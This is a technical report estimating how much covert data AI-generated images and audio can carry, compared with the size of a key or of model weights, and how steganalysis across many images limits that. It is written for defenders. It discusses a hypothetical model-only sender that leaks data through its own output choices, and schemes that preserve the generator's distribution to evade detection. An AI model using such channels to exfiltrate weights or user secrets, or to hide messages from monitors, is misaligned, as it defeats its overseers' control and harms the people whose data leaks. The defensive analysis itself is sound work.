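# How much hidden data generated images and audio can carry, compared with the size of model weights

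## Hidden bits, traffic volume and file sizes

An AI service that generates images and audio sends files to its users, and each file has room for some hidden data. The risk depends on the size of what is leaked. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes. The weights of a large AI model, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone with a copy run it, take up terabytes. One terabyte is about 31 billion times the size of the key, so a channel that carries a few hundred bits a day can leak the key within a day but would need tens of millions of years to leak the weights.

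To estimate the risk, a defender needs to know the size of the payload (the hidden data someone wants to send), the number of files that go out, and the hidden capacity of each file (the number of payload bits it delivers to a receiver). The operator of a service can count the files and look up the payload size. Measuring hidden capacity takes experiments, and the result depends on what happens to the file on its way out.

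### Pixels and compression

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. A digital image is a grid of pixels, and an uncompressed colour pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue. Three bytes allow about 16.8 million colours, many of which the eye cannot tell apart. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) describes this redundancy in its account of data hiding. Small changes to pixel values can therefore carry data that no viewer notices.

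*We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) notes that each possible message needs its own distinct image, so no message can be longer than the uncompressed image. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, this upper limit is 1.57 million bits, or 24 bits per pixel (bpp). Practical capacities are far lower, because a sender who used all 24 bpp would replace the picture with the message. Some papers, including *We Can Hide More Bits*, divide by pixels times colour channels, which makes the figure for the same payload a third as large.

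Most images are compressed before they are shared. Lossy compression shrinks a file by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The JPEG format, for example, cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, some more coarsely than others. This rounding can destroy hidden data because it removes the same faint detail that a sender would like to use. In *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), a hiding network trained without any simulated damage coped with noise and colour shifts but failed immediately under blur or any level of JPEG compression. A payload needs stronger changes to the image to survive, and these leave room for fewer bits. Residual capacity is the capacity that remains after compression, resizing or deliberate cleaning. The same applies to audio, with sound samples in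 place of pixels and capacity measured per second instead of per image.

### Steganography and watermarking

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. Someone who wants to smuggle data out would normally encrypt it first and then hide the result.

Watermarking uses the same techniques to show where a piece of media came from. A service puts an invisible mark into each image so that somebody can later trace the image to the service, or even to the user who asked for it. Petrov and colleagues list Meta AI, Adobe Firefly and Google Imagen among the commercial systems that already do this. According to *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026), European rules now require providers of generative models to mark their output. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey,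 distinguishes zero-bit marks, which show only that a watermark is present, from multi-bit marks, which carry a string such as a user number. Multi-bit marks give a capacity figure directly.

Much of the evidence on how many bits survive ordinary handling comes from watermarking research. Its payloads are harmless, but the results also apply to theft, because a channel carries a stolen key the same way it carries a serial number. Gesny and Giboulot adopt a textbook definition of multi-bit watermarking as the "reliable transmission of a message over an unreliable channel", and they test existing systems with random messages. An encrypted key looks like a random message, so a system that delivers 100 random bits through JPEG compression would also deliver 100 bits of an encrypted key.

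The two fields have also shared methods for decades. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reviews hiding techniques, many of which began as ways to embed copyright marks and serial numbers in digital audio and video. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) treats watermarking, fingerprinting and steganography as applications of one mathematical problem, in which a sender hides a message in a host signal with limited distortion, an attacker may distort the signal further, and the receiver must still recover the message.

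Watermark capacities can understate or overstate how much data a thief could hide. They can be too low because a watermark is designed to survive cropping and recompression, which reduces the number of bits it can carry, while a thief whose files arrive unaltered doesn't need that protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compares watermarking with steganography in text. Even the highest-throughput watermarks in its comparison embed about one bit per block of text, although a block holds roughly 128 bits of randomness. Steganography that assumes nobody alters the text can use nearly all of that randomness. Watermark capacities can also be too high, because a watermark does not have to stay secret. A service may announce that it marks every image, whereas a thief needs the altered files to pass for ordinary ones. Watermarking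 results are therefore good evidence of how many bits survive handling but weak evidence of how many would escape a detector.

### Who does the hiding

Capacity also depends on what the sender can control. A server-level sender is an intruder who controls the machine that writes the output files and can set any byte in them. Rinberg and colleagues assume this kind of attacker for text, one who has taken over the inference server (the machine that runs the model) and can rewrite every reply. They explicitly exclude the case in which a model gives away its own weights through its intended behaviour. The sender in that case is model-only, meaning a model that can choose among its possible outputs but cannot alter the files or the server. If such a model can paint a bus red or blue, and the receiver knows to look at the bus, its choice of colour carries one bit.

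Rates for data added to finished images, speech or music apply to the server-level sender, because adding the data requires write access to the file. Rates for data hidden in an image generator's random choices are the relevant ceiling for a model-only sender, which can hide data only through its choices. That ceiling is probably too high, because some methods set the random numbers that feed the generator. Doing so requires control of the sampling code, and a model on its own would struggle to match those rates. Cleaning also affects the two senders differently. A filter that removes faint pixel noise can destroy a server-level payload but leave a model's choices, such as drawing a bus in red, intact.

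The senders also differ in what data they can access. An intruder on the server can read the weights as a file. A model computes with its weights but ordinarily cannot read them as data unless someone gives it a tool that can open the file. A model acting alone does have access to what passes through its conversations, such as a user's records or a key someone pasted into a prompt. Those payloads are small, so they suit a low-capacity channel.

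### The leak-time formula

The time that a leak takes follows from a division:

T = S / (f n c)

Here S is the payload size in bits, n is the number of files the service sends per day, f is the share of those files that the sender controls and the receiver can collect, and c is the net number of hidden bits per file. T is in days. Files that the receiver can't collect don't count toward f because they deliver none of the payload.

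Suppose a small service sends 100 images a day and an intruder controls 10 of them. If each carries 56 net bits, the payload that Tancik and colleagues recovered from images of 400 by 400 pixels, the intruder can send 560 bits a day. At that rate, a 256-bit key needs five images and takes about 11 hours to send, while one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 39 million years. If the service sent a million times as many images and the intruder still controlled a tenth of them, the weights would take about 39 years and the key about 0.04 seconds.

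Rinberg and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their estimate for a one-terabyte model and text traffic of 1,000 gigabytes a day (the paper prints "Gb", but only gigabytes give its result). If an intruder could use all of that traffic to carry the weights, extracting them would take about a day. The paper's verification scheme keeps the hidden share below 0.5% of the traffic, which raises the time to more than 200 days.

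Whether a given T is safe depends on what else happens during that time. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before any person can react, leaks over days or weeks, which give a response team a chance to step in, and leaks over months or years, after which the stolen model may no longer be worth much. A key is useful only until its owner replaces it.

The formula leaves out the labels a receiver needs to put the pieces in order if the files have no usable order. This omission matters mostly for large payloads. For a terabyte sent in 56-bit pieces, each label takes 39 bits and leaves 17 for the weights, which makes the leak more than three times slower. Each piece of the key needs only a 3-bit label, so the key still fits in five images.

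A different correction helps the thief, because weights contain redundant bits and S can therefore be smaller than the file on disk. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* cites earlier measurements which imply that 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight of some pretrained networks are dispensable. Removing them would cut S by 59% to 84%, though the reduction would be smaller for a model already stored at lower precision. A random key can't be compressed. All of these corrections are far too small to close the gap of ten orders of magnitude between the two payloads.

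### How errors reduce capacity

The c in the formula counts net bits, and a file usually has to carry more raw bits than that. After compression or resizing, the receiver misreads some raw bits without knowing which ones. The sender therefore uses some of the raw bits as redundancy in an error-correcting code, so that the receiver can correct the errors. Gesny and Giboulot call the sequence that goes into the image a codeword and the content that the receiver extracts from it a message.

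The share of raw bits that the receiver reads wrongly is the bit error rate, p. If a file carries k raw bits, the receiver can recover at most

k (1 − H(p)) net bits, with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the binary entropy function. Here it gives the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a particular raw bit arrives flipped, which happens with probability p. At p = 0 there is no uncertainty, so no information is lost. When p reaches 0.5, each received bit is as likely to be wrong as right, so it carries no information about the bit that was sent.

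| Bit error rate p | H(p) | Net bits from 1,000 raw bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 919 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 500 |
| 0.49 | 0.9997 | 0.29 |

Capacity falls fastest when errors are rare. An error rate of 0.01 reduces it by 8%, and a rate of 0.11 halves it. A little capacity remains even as the error rate approaches 0.5. At 0.49, a sender needs about 3,500 raw bits for each net bit, or roughly 890,000 for a 256-bit key. A defender who raises the error rate from 0.01 to 0.49 slows a leak by a factor of about 3,200, which is ample protection for weights but may not be enough for a key on a busy service.

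Papers often report bit accuracy, the share of bits read correctly, but this is misleading when methods embed different numbers of bits. *Video Seal* (2024), which presents a watermarking system for video and images, gives an example in which the less accurate method can carry more data. A method that embeds 64 bits with 99% accuracy delivers at most 58.8 net bits, while one that embeds 128 bits with 90% accuracy delivers up to 68.0.

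The formula gives an upper limit, and working systems carry less. Tancik and colleagues embedded 100 raw bits and designed their system to read at least 95% of them correctly. At 95% accuracy the limit is 71 net bits, and their error-correcting code delivered 56. They also applied the formula to images they had printed and then photographed with a phone. Their network read 99% of the bits correctly, which works out at 571 net bits per million pixels. An older network, designed for undamaged files and retrained for the comparison, read 51% correctly, which works out at half a bit per million pixels.

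The type of damage to a file can matter more than the amount. Gesny and Giboulot measured net bits per raw bit for several systems on 10,000 images. Adobe's watermarking system TrustMark delivered 0.95 net bits per raw bit after JPEG compression at quality 50, but none after a crop or a 90-degree rotation. Meta's PixelSeal delivered 0.88 after the same compression, 0.75 after the crop and 0.79 after the rotation. A figure for residual capacity therefore means little unless the source names both the hiding method and what was done to the file.

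All of these calculations assume that errors strike each bit independently and with the same probability. Real damage is more clustered. A crop removes a whole region, and a resize that ruins one image may leave the next one readable. Clustered errors can leave more capacity than the formula predicts, which should concern a defender. Suppose that half of the files arrive perfectly and the other half arrive as noise. The average error rate is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.19 net bits per raw bit. A receiver who can tell the good files from the bad ones can discard the bad ones and get 0.5. An estimate based on the average error rate over a varied set of images can therefore understate the leak by more than half.

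### Measuring visible change

A capacity figure also needs a measure of how much the sender altered the file, because a sender can hide more data by damaging the image more. Two measures are common in the literature. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared difference between the original and altered pixel values on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the two images, and a lower score means a closer match.

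At a PSNR of 40 decibels, the typical pixel value is off by about 2.5 steps on a scale of 255. PSNR is convenient for theory because a minimum PSNR sets a maximum distance from the original image. Petrov and colleagues derive their capacity limits by counting the distinct images within that distance. But PSNR is a poor guide to what people see. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared PSNR and other simple formulas with a large set of human judgments and found that network features matched the judgments much better, which is the reason to use LPIPS.

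Tancik and colleagues show how extra bits reduce image quality on both scales. They trained separate networks to hide different numbers of bits in images of the same size. Going from 50 to 200 raw bits lowered the PSNR from 29.9 to 21.8 decibels and raised the LPIPS from 0.100 to 0.184. They chose 100 bits because the damage beyond that was much easier to see. PSNR and LPIPS both concern how the image looks to a human viewer. Software that looks for hidden data relies instead on statistical traces, and changes far too faint for the eye can still leave them.

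## Bits added to a finished image

An intruder who controls the server can alter an image after the generator has finished it. Watermarking systems do the same thing openly, and according to Petrov and colleagues the best of them hide about 100 to 200 bits at a PSNR above 40 decibels. That is a tiny fraction of the 1.57 million bits in an uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Petrov and colleagues ask whether current systems are close to a natural limit or leave most of the image's capacity unused. A limit near 200 bits would make the amount an intruder could leak per image predictable, but if most of the capacity is unused, a better hiding method could increase that amount at any time.

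### Counting the usable images

Each possible message needs its own image, so the sender must choose from two images to hide one bit, four to hide two bits, and 2^L to hide L bits. Capacity in bits is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of images the sender may use.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 channel values, three for each pixel, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Petrov and colleagues treat an image as a point in a space with one axis for each channel value. All possible images form a grid of points inside a cube, and choosing one point from the whole grid can encode about 1.57 million bits.

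A sender who wants the picture to look unchanged can use only the points near the original. A minimum PSNR of τ decibels sets the greatest distance allowed:

ε = 255 √n · 10^(−τ/20)

Here n is the number of channel values. The usable images are the grid points inside both the cube and a ball of radius ε around the original. There are too many points to list, but the volume of the ball approximates their number because each point takes up one unit of volume. For a plain grey image, this gives about 600,000 bits at 42 decibels and about 500,000 at 45. At 42 decibels, the typical channel value moves by two steps, and the capacity is just over three bits per value.

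Grey is the most favourable case because every value has room to move up and down. In the worst case, every value is already 0 or 255 and can move only one way. This reduces the capacity by at most one bit per channel value, which still leaves roughly 400,000 bits at 42 decibels.

The receiver usually doesn't have the original image, so an altered version of one picture could be confused with an identical altered version of another. To estimate how much capacity is lost by preventing this, Petrov and colleagues used a neural image compressor whose format can express at most 2^10,240 different pictures of this size. Even if all of them fell inside the same ball, keeping them apart would reduce the capacity by only 10,240 bits.

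### What a crop or compression leaves

Cropping, rotating or compressing an image can turn two different images into the same one, so the receiver can't tell their messages apart. Petrov and colleagues write each operation as a matrix that converts the old channel values into new ones, followed by rounding to whole numbers. The matrix squeezes the ball of usable images in some directions, pushing neighbouring images so close together that rounding merges them. It also stretches the ball in other directions, but this creates no new messages.

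A simple way to estimate how many bits survive an operation is to reduce the count for every direction it squeezes, ignore every direction it stretches, and drop every direction it flattens completely. At 40 decibels, this leaves about 98,000 bits after a crop to a quarter of the image. The estimate can be too low or too high. In one two-dimensional example the true count was 20% higher than estimated, and in another it was 16% lower.

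The paper therefore also derives a guaranteed minimum. If at most K usable images can merge into any single image, then N usable images leave at least N/K distinct ones, so the capacity falls by at most log₂ K bits. The minimum for a 256 by 256 image at 42 decibels is as follows.

| Operation the message must survive | Guaranteed minimum, in bits |
|---|---|
| Mirror flip | 602,353 |
| Linearized JPEG, three strengths | 26,273 to 27,020 |
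| Rotation by 15 to 45 degrees | 14,676 to 16,502 |
| Mildest crop | 20,958 |
| Middle crop | 3,013 |
| Harshest crop | 904 |

Petrov and colleagues call these figures strongly conservative because the calculation assumes that every surviving image has absorbed the maximum number of originals, K, although most will have absorbed fewer. The calculation also overstates K. Finding K exactly would require the volume of a tilted, many-sided shape, which is intractable, so the calculation uses the volume of an upright box that encloses the shape and can be far larger.

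In the JPEG row, linearized JPEG at the mildest of the three strengths only lowers the resolution of the colour information. This halves the capacity under the simple estimate, to about 300,000 bits. The guaranteed minimum is 27,020 bits.

However, the JPEG figures are conservative only for a linearized version of JPEG, so the minimum of about 26,000 bits does not carry over to an ordinary JPEG file. A matrix cannot represent JPEG's rounding, so the linearized version removes the finest wave patterns and leaves the others exact. The paper describes the result as a very close approximation to JPEG, and the pictures do look similar, but the omitted rounding is the step that harms hidden data. In the paper's example rounding table, the intervals run from 10 to 121 units, while an evenly spread change at 42 decibels moves each pattern by only about two. Rounding would erase most of such a change.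 A sender would have to make larger changes to fewer patterns, which leaves room for fewer bits.

### Tests on a grey image

Even the low figures in the table exceed the 100 to 200 bits of working systems. Petrov and colleagues consider five explanations:

- Working systems must survive more complicated damage than the theory covers.
- They must satisfy stricter standards of visual quality than PSNR.
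- They must handle varied real photographs, and the cost of this is higher than estimated.
- The bounds are too high, and no practical method can approach them.
- The hiding networks are simply much worse than they could be.

To test the first three, they retrained Video Seal, Meta's watermarking network, on a single grey image of 256 by 256 pixels, with no simulated damage and no quality requirement except a small average pixel error. The bound for this task is around 600,000 bits. The network learned to hide 128, 256 and 512 bits without errors, at a PSNR above 51 decibels. It failed at 1,024 bits, where the best run read 89.6% of the bits correctly and its PSNR dropped to 40 decibels. Under the error-rate formula, that run delivers at most 532 net bits, hardly more than the 512-bit version, so the network itself seems to be limited to around 500 bits.

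Image size made almost no difference to that ceiling. On a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, one sixty-fourth of the original area, the network again embedded 512 bits but failed at 1,024. Sixty-four of these small images tiled together cover the original area and carry 32,768 bits at 41.7 decibels. The same architecture could therefore carry 64 times as much if it used the whole picture.

Much simpler designs did better. A hiding network and a reading network, each with one linear layer, handled 2,048 bits without errors at 40.4 decibels, after 50 rounds of training instead of 600. A handcrafted scheme with no training reached 456,509 bits at 42 decibels. That figure comes from fitting the largest possible cube inside the ball of usable images. The cube allows five levels, or 2.32 bits, for each of the 196,608 channel values. The total is about three quarters of the theoretical bound. However,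 almost any later processing would scramble the hidden data, because the levels are only one step apart.

Petrov and colleagues infer that the gap is due to poor networks. The network failed even without complicated damage, strict quality standards or varied photographs, so they rule these out as explanations. They also infer that the bounds are realistic, because the handcrafted scheme came close to one of them.

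The inference holds for the network. It stalls at around 500 bits even when the image is undamaged, so its results don't show how much an image can carry through compression. That amount may still be small. The handcrafted scheme came close to the bound for an untouched grey image, but nobody has come close to the bounds for cropped or compressed ones. The network could have a ceiling near 500 bits while messages that must stay invisible and survive ordinary handling have a real limit of perhaps a few thousand. Tests on undamaged images can't establish whether that lower limit exists.

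The theory has other gaps that could hide such a limit. PSNR treats every pixel alike, although a viewer is far more likely to notice faint speckle in a clear sky than in gravel. A stricter measure of quality would exclude some of the images in the count, and nobody knows how many. The bounds also cover only one linear operation at a time, whereas a leaked image may go through an unknown sequence of them. Finally, the calculations become unmanageable for large images, so the figures that account for robustness come from images of 16 by 16 pixels, scaled up by area. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and accept that working systems might still be near a ceiling once robustness and quality both count, so they built a larger watermarking system to find out.

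### Chunky Seal

Chunky Seal is an enlarged version of Video Seal that hides 1,024 raw bits instead of 256. Its hiding network has roughly a billion parameters and is about 90 times as large as Video Seal's, while its reading network is 23 times as large. It also spreads the message over all three colour channels, whereas Video Seal alters only brightness.

The main test used photographs from SA-1B, a collection of large images, at their original resolution. After JPEG compression at quality 50 to 80, Chunky Seal read 98.79% of its bits correctly, against 99.74% for Video Seal. The paper reports only accuracy, but by the error-rate formula these figures correspond to about 927 net bits per image for Chunky Seal and 249 for Video Seal. Chunky Seal altered the images slightly less as measured by average PSNR (45.3 decibels against 44.4), but more as measured by LPIPS (0.0085 against 0.0019).

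The appendix reports a much less favourable result on COCO, a collection of smaller photographs. Chunky Seal's accuracy at JPEG quality 50 fell to 72.47%, while Video Seal's stayed at 98.74%. The net figures below apply the same formula to the accuracies in the appendix.

| Photographs and JPEG quality | Chunky Seal, net bits | Video Seal, net bits |
|---|---|---|
| SA-1B, quality 50 | 900 | 247 |
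| COCO, quality 90 | 657 | 252 |
| COCO, quality 70 | 349 | 245 |
| COCO, quality 50 | 155 | 231 |
| COCO, quality 40 | 76 | 217 |

On the smaller photographs, the larger system delivers less data than the one it was meant to replace once JPEG quality falls below a point somewhere between 70 and 60. This is probably because both networks work at 256 by 256 pixels and stretch the resulting pattern to fit the picture. Stretching it over a large photograph makes the pattern broad and smooth, which JPEG preserves well, but on a small photograph it stays fine enough for JPEG's rounding to damage it. The net figures are also calculated from average accuracy, which can understate the amount of data leaked when damage varies between photographs.

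Results that depend this much on the choice of photographs are hard to compare between papers. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that developers test each new watermark on their own images and at their own embedding strength. The paper's benchmark applies the same tests to openly available systems, and PixelSeal, a later system from Meta, gave the best balance for images.

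Chunky Seal supports the argument less than its 1,024-bit payload suggests. It rules out a ceiling at 256 bits, at least for large photographs, but its 927 net bits are still far below the theoretical bounds. It also doesn't reach the guaranteed minimum of 904 bits for the harshest crop, because the payload can't be recovered afterward. On SA-1B, its accuracy after a crop to 32% was 49.7%, no better than guessing. Accuracy was also no better than guessing after a 30-degree rotation, where the theoretical minimum is at least 14,676 bits. Chunky Seal was trained only on small rotations, so this failure is little evidence of what a system trained on large ones could do.

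### Higher capacities in 2026

Gesny and Giboulot agree that current systems waste capacity but reject a larger network as the solution. They examined the reading networks of PixelSeal, Video Seal and TrustMark. Each network reduces an image to a long list of numbers, which a final layer converts into bits. They found about as many useful directions in that list as there were raw bits, and most of the other directions carried nothing. Each useful direction also took only one of two values, so it could carry at most one bit, however clean the file was.

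Gesny and Giboulot's own system, SNW (Secure Neural Watermarking), keeps PixelSeal's architecture and simulated damage but drops the final layer and trains the network to use every direction. At a PSNR of 48 decibels on 1024 by 1024 pixel images, SNW carried up to 656 bits, and it had about 2.5 times PixelSeal's capacity after both compression and geometric changes. Its LPIPS was 0.0047, against 0.0034 for PixelSeal. They expect further gains from letting each direction take more than two values, but their comparison uses only two.

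The SNW result is better evidence of unused capacity than the grey-image tests, because SNW worked on real photographs and its messages had to survive damage. It is also more worrying for a defender than Chunky Seal, because it shows that an intruder could exceed 256 bits by changing the training, without a billion-parameter network.

*High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger capacity of 32,768 raw bits in an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, or 0.0313 bpp. The system divides the image into blocks and hides a different part of the message in each, so capacity grows with the image's area, unlike in Video Seal. After JPEG compression at quality 50, it read 98.5% of the bits correctly on photographs from the Mirflickr collection, which is about 29,100 net bits per image by the error-rate formula. Halving the image's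 scale lowered accuracy to 97.1%, or about 26,500 net bits.

The extra capacity comes partly from stronger changes to the picture. The PSNR was 37.2 decibels, so the typical channel value was off by 3.5 steps, compared with 1.4 for Chunky Seal on SA-1B and 1.0 for SNW. Wu and colleagues report that viewers could not see the difference at normal size, but that magnification revealed traces along the edges of the blocks. A weaker setting raises the PSNR above 40 decibels but reduces accuracy somewhat. The paper's robustness figures are all for the stronger setting, and rotation was not tested. The tests used only 100 images from each of three collections, and most of these were low-resolution pictures enlarged to 1024 by 1024 pixels. Wu and colleagues attribute the visible edges to the enlargement, which creates smooth areas where changes stand out. This smoothness may also have made the message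 easier to read.

LISO-JPEG, an older method cited by Petrov and colleagues, carried about 1 bit per pixel and could survive JPEG compression at quality 80, but only by lowering the image's PSNR to 19.7 decibels. The typical channel value was off by about 26 steps, so no service could pass off such an image as normal output.

### Which rate to plan for

The gap between the bounds and the working systems matters only if something processes the image after the intruder has altered it. If the service sends uncompressed or losslessly compressed files and nothing changes them on the way, the rate to plan for is hundreds of thousands of bits for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, and 16 times as many for one of 1024 by 1024. The handcrafted scheme already comes close to the limit, so the intruder needs no new method. The constraint in this case is the risk of statistical detection, which neither PSNR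 nor the watermarking tests measure.

Compression limits hidden data only if the intruder can't control it. A sender with server-level access who writes the JPEG file can add the payload after the rounding step, and the file then arrives unchanged. The lower rates apply when another machine recompresses the image, or when the receiver has to download it from a website that recompresses images.

The measured amount of hidden data that survives later compression varies widely. Chunky Seal delivers about 155 to 985 net bits per image, depending on the photographs and the JPEG quality, which ranged from 50 to 90. The system of Wu and colleagues delivers about 29,000 from a one-megapixel image if the thief accepts stronger changes to it. Sensible planning rates are 1,000 bits per image for nearly invisible changes and 30,000 bits per megapixel for a thief who takes more risk with image quality.

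The theoretical bounds are a poor basis for a higher estimate, because the figures for compressed images leave out JPEG's rounding and no system has come near them on real photographs. But they are a reason to leave a margin above what today's systems achieve. A defender who had treated PixelSeal's 256 bits as the maximum would have underestimated capacity by a factor of about 2.5 at the same PSNR, and by a factor of more than 100 if the sender accepted a PSNR of 37 decibels.

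## Detection across many images

An intruder who hides data in images also has to avoid leaving statistical traces. Steganalysis software, which detects hidden data, measures features of a file, such as how often neighbouring values differ by a given amount, and combines them into a score. Hidden data shifts the score slightly. Ordinary differences between images shift it too, so a small payload in one image is easy to miss. Over many images, the ordinary differences average out, while the shift from the hidden data remains.

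### Pooling weak evidence

*Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019), an Oxford student project, helps to show how much a monitor gains from examining many images. Vlasov hid 36,223 bits in each of several thousand greyscale JPEG photographs of 1056 by 792 pixels, then trained a detector on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half. The detector's error rate, which averages the share of clean images it flagged and the share of altered images it missed, was 22.5%. Guessing would score 50%.

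A sender who hid only 1,000 bits per image would be much harder to detect from a single image. If the score shifts in proportion to the payload and ordinary variation follows a bell curve, the detector's error rate on one image rises to about 49%. A monitor who adds up the scores of N images gets N times the shift but only √N times the variation, so the hidden data stands out √N times as clearly.

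| Images pooled, 1,000 hidden bits in each | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 2% |

These estimates are rough. Vlasov's hiding method places its changes where they are hardest to detect, so a small payload may shift the score less than proportionally. They also assume that the monitor knows which images came from the same sender and what clean images score on average. Still, they show how a detector that is nearly useless on one file can become reliable over a long stream of files.

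### The square-root law

A sender who uses more images has to hide less data in each one to keep the risk of detection constant. According to the square-root law of steganographic capacity, the total payload at that constant risk grows only with the square root of the amount of cover material (the unaltered files or pixels available for hiding data). The law applies when the sender's model of normal images is imperfect, so that altered files differ statistically from clean ones.

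*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves a simple version. An image has n independent pixels, each 0 or 1. A clean pixel is 1 with probability p. The message occupies about m randomly chosen pixels, which are 1 with a different probability, q. The monitor counts the ones. The message shifts the expected count by m(q − p), while the count for a clean image has a standard deviation of √(n p(1 − p)). Detection therefore depends on the ratio m/√n. If this ratio grows without limit as n increases, the monitor's error rate falls toward zero. If it shrinks toward zero, the performance of every detector approaches random guessing.

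For example, suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. In an image of one million pixels, the count varies by about 500, and a message in 5,000 pixels shifts the count by the same amount. With four million pixels, the count varies by about 1,000, so the sender can use 10,000 pixels at the same risk, which doubles the payload for four times as much cover material.

The proof that no other detector can do better uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence an observation gives, on average, for telling one distribution from another. The divergence is zero when a file carries no payload, and it can never be negative. Its curve is therefore flat at zero, and for small payloads it rises with the square of the payload. If each file carries b bits and gives evidence ab², where a is a constant, N independent files together give

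E = N a b².

Keeping E fixed means that b = √(E/(aN)), so the total payload is

N b = √(E N / a).

Halving the payload per file cuts the evidence from each file to a quarter. The sender can then use four times as many files and hide twice as much in total, without increasing the total evidence.

Suppose one image can safely carry 1,000 bits. At the same risk of detection, 100 million images can carry a total of 1,000 × √100,000,000, or 10 million bits. That is 1.25 megabytes, or a tenth of a bit per image. At a constant 1,000 bits per image, the total would be 12.5 gigabytes.

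| Payload | Images needed at a constant 1,000 bits each | Images needed under the law |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 1 | 1 |
| One megabyte | 8,000 | 64 million |
| One terabyte | 8 billion | 64 billion billion |

At 100 million images a day, sending the terabyte would take 80 days at the constant rate and about 1.75 billion years under the law. A sender who accepts more risk can hide more data, but not enough to make sending the terabyte practical. At 36,223 bits per image, Vlasov's detector was wrong 22.5% of the time. If that is the limit for one image, 100 million images can carry 45 megabytes, and the terabyte still needs about 49 million billion images. The key fits in a single image, so the law does not protect it.

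The monitor benefits fully from the law only if it keeps its statistics. If it discards them every night, the sender can send another 1.25 megabytes each day. The total then grows in proportion to time, and the terabyte takes about 2,200 years instead of 1.75 billion. The law also limits only senders whose files somebody tests. Vlasov cites a General Electric employee who allegedly hid 40 Excel and MATLAB files in a picture of a sunset and emailed it to himself in 2018. The company's intrusion detection system did not flag the email.

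### Experiments on photographs

Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested the law on real images in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008). They treated small regions of an image as separate files, so the law about many files also predicted how capacity grows with the size of a single image. They hid data in uncompressed and JPEG images using three existing methods, then measured detectability with four detectors over a range of payloads and image sizes. The results closely followed a square-root law.

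The JPEG test used nsF5, a method that hides bits in the rounded strengths of JPEG's wave patterns. The detector computed 274 features of each image and passed them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. The team tested payloads that stayed fixed, grew with the square root of image size, or grew in proportion to image size. They measured size as the number of nonzero strengths, because nsF5 can use only those.

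*Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) plots the largest payload that keeps the detector's error at a fixed level against image size. The fitted exponents are 0.53 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 predicted by a square-root law and well below the 1 expected if the payload per pixel were constant.

Vlasov repeated the JPEG experiment with newer tools because both hiding and detection had improved since 2008. The hiding method, J-UNIWARD, concentrates its changes in textured areas. The detector used 22,510 features. Vlasov used two sets of photographs, 9,539 from a single camera and 10,000 from seven cameras, and cropped those in each set to eight or ten sizes.

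As the images grew, detection became less accurate with a fixed payload and more accurate with a payload proportional to the number of pixels, N. Accuracy stayed roughly constant when the payload grew with √N, and slightly closer to constant with √N log N. The logarithm makes little difference to a defender, since for 100 million one-megapixel images it would raise the total payload from 1.25 to about 2.9 megabytes.

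Vlasov ran the detector only once for each combination of image set, size and payload, so the small advantage of the logarithmic version could be partly chance. A bigger limitation is the narrow range of sizes. Without the smallest size, which Vlasov treated as an outlier, the single-camera images differ in area by a factor of only about eight. Applying the law to 100 million images extrapolates far beyond that range, and the case for doing so depends on the proof.

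### Conditions and exceptions

The simplest proofs assume that pixels or files are independent. Neighbouring pixels depend on each other, so *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to images in which each pixel depends on the one before it. Vlasov reports a later extension to two-dimensional dependence. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for separate images than for parts of one image, so the law fits a stream of files better than it fits the single photographs in the experiments.

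How much a sender can hide depends on the content of the images as well as their number. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) derives a payload formula from the law but warns against using it unchanged, because a smooth image is much less secure than a textured one. A sender who can choose among a service's outputs would pick images of gravel and foliage over clear skies, and so hide more than the average over all images would suggest.

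The most important exception is a sender who can reproduce the distribution of normal images exactly. The altered files are then statistically identical to clean ones, so collecting more of them gives the monitor no more evidence. The amount of data that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the number of files, and the terabyte again needs only 8 billion images at 1,000 bits each. Filler, Ker and Fridrich considered such a system unlikely for digital media because neither side knows the true distribution of photographs. That argument is weaker for AI-generated images, because their distribution comes from a program that an intruder on the server can run. Schemes that preserve the generator's distribution are therefore especially important.

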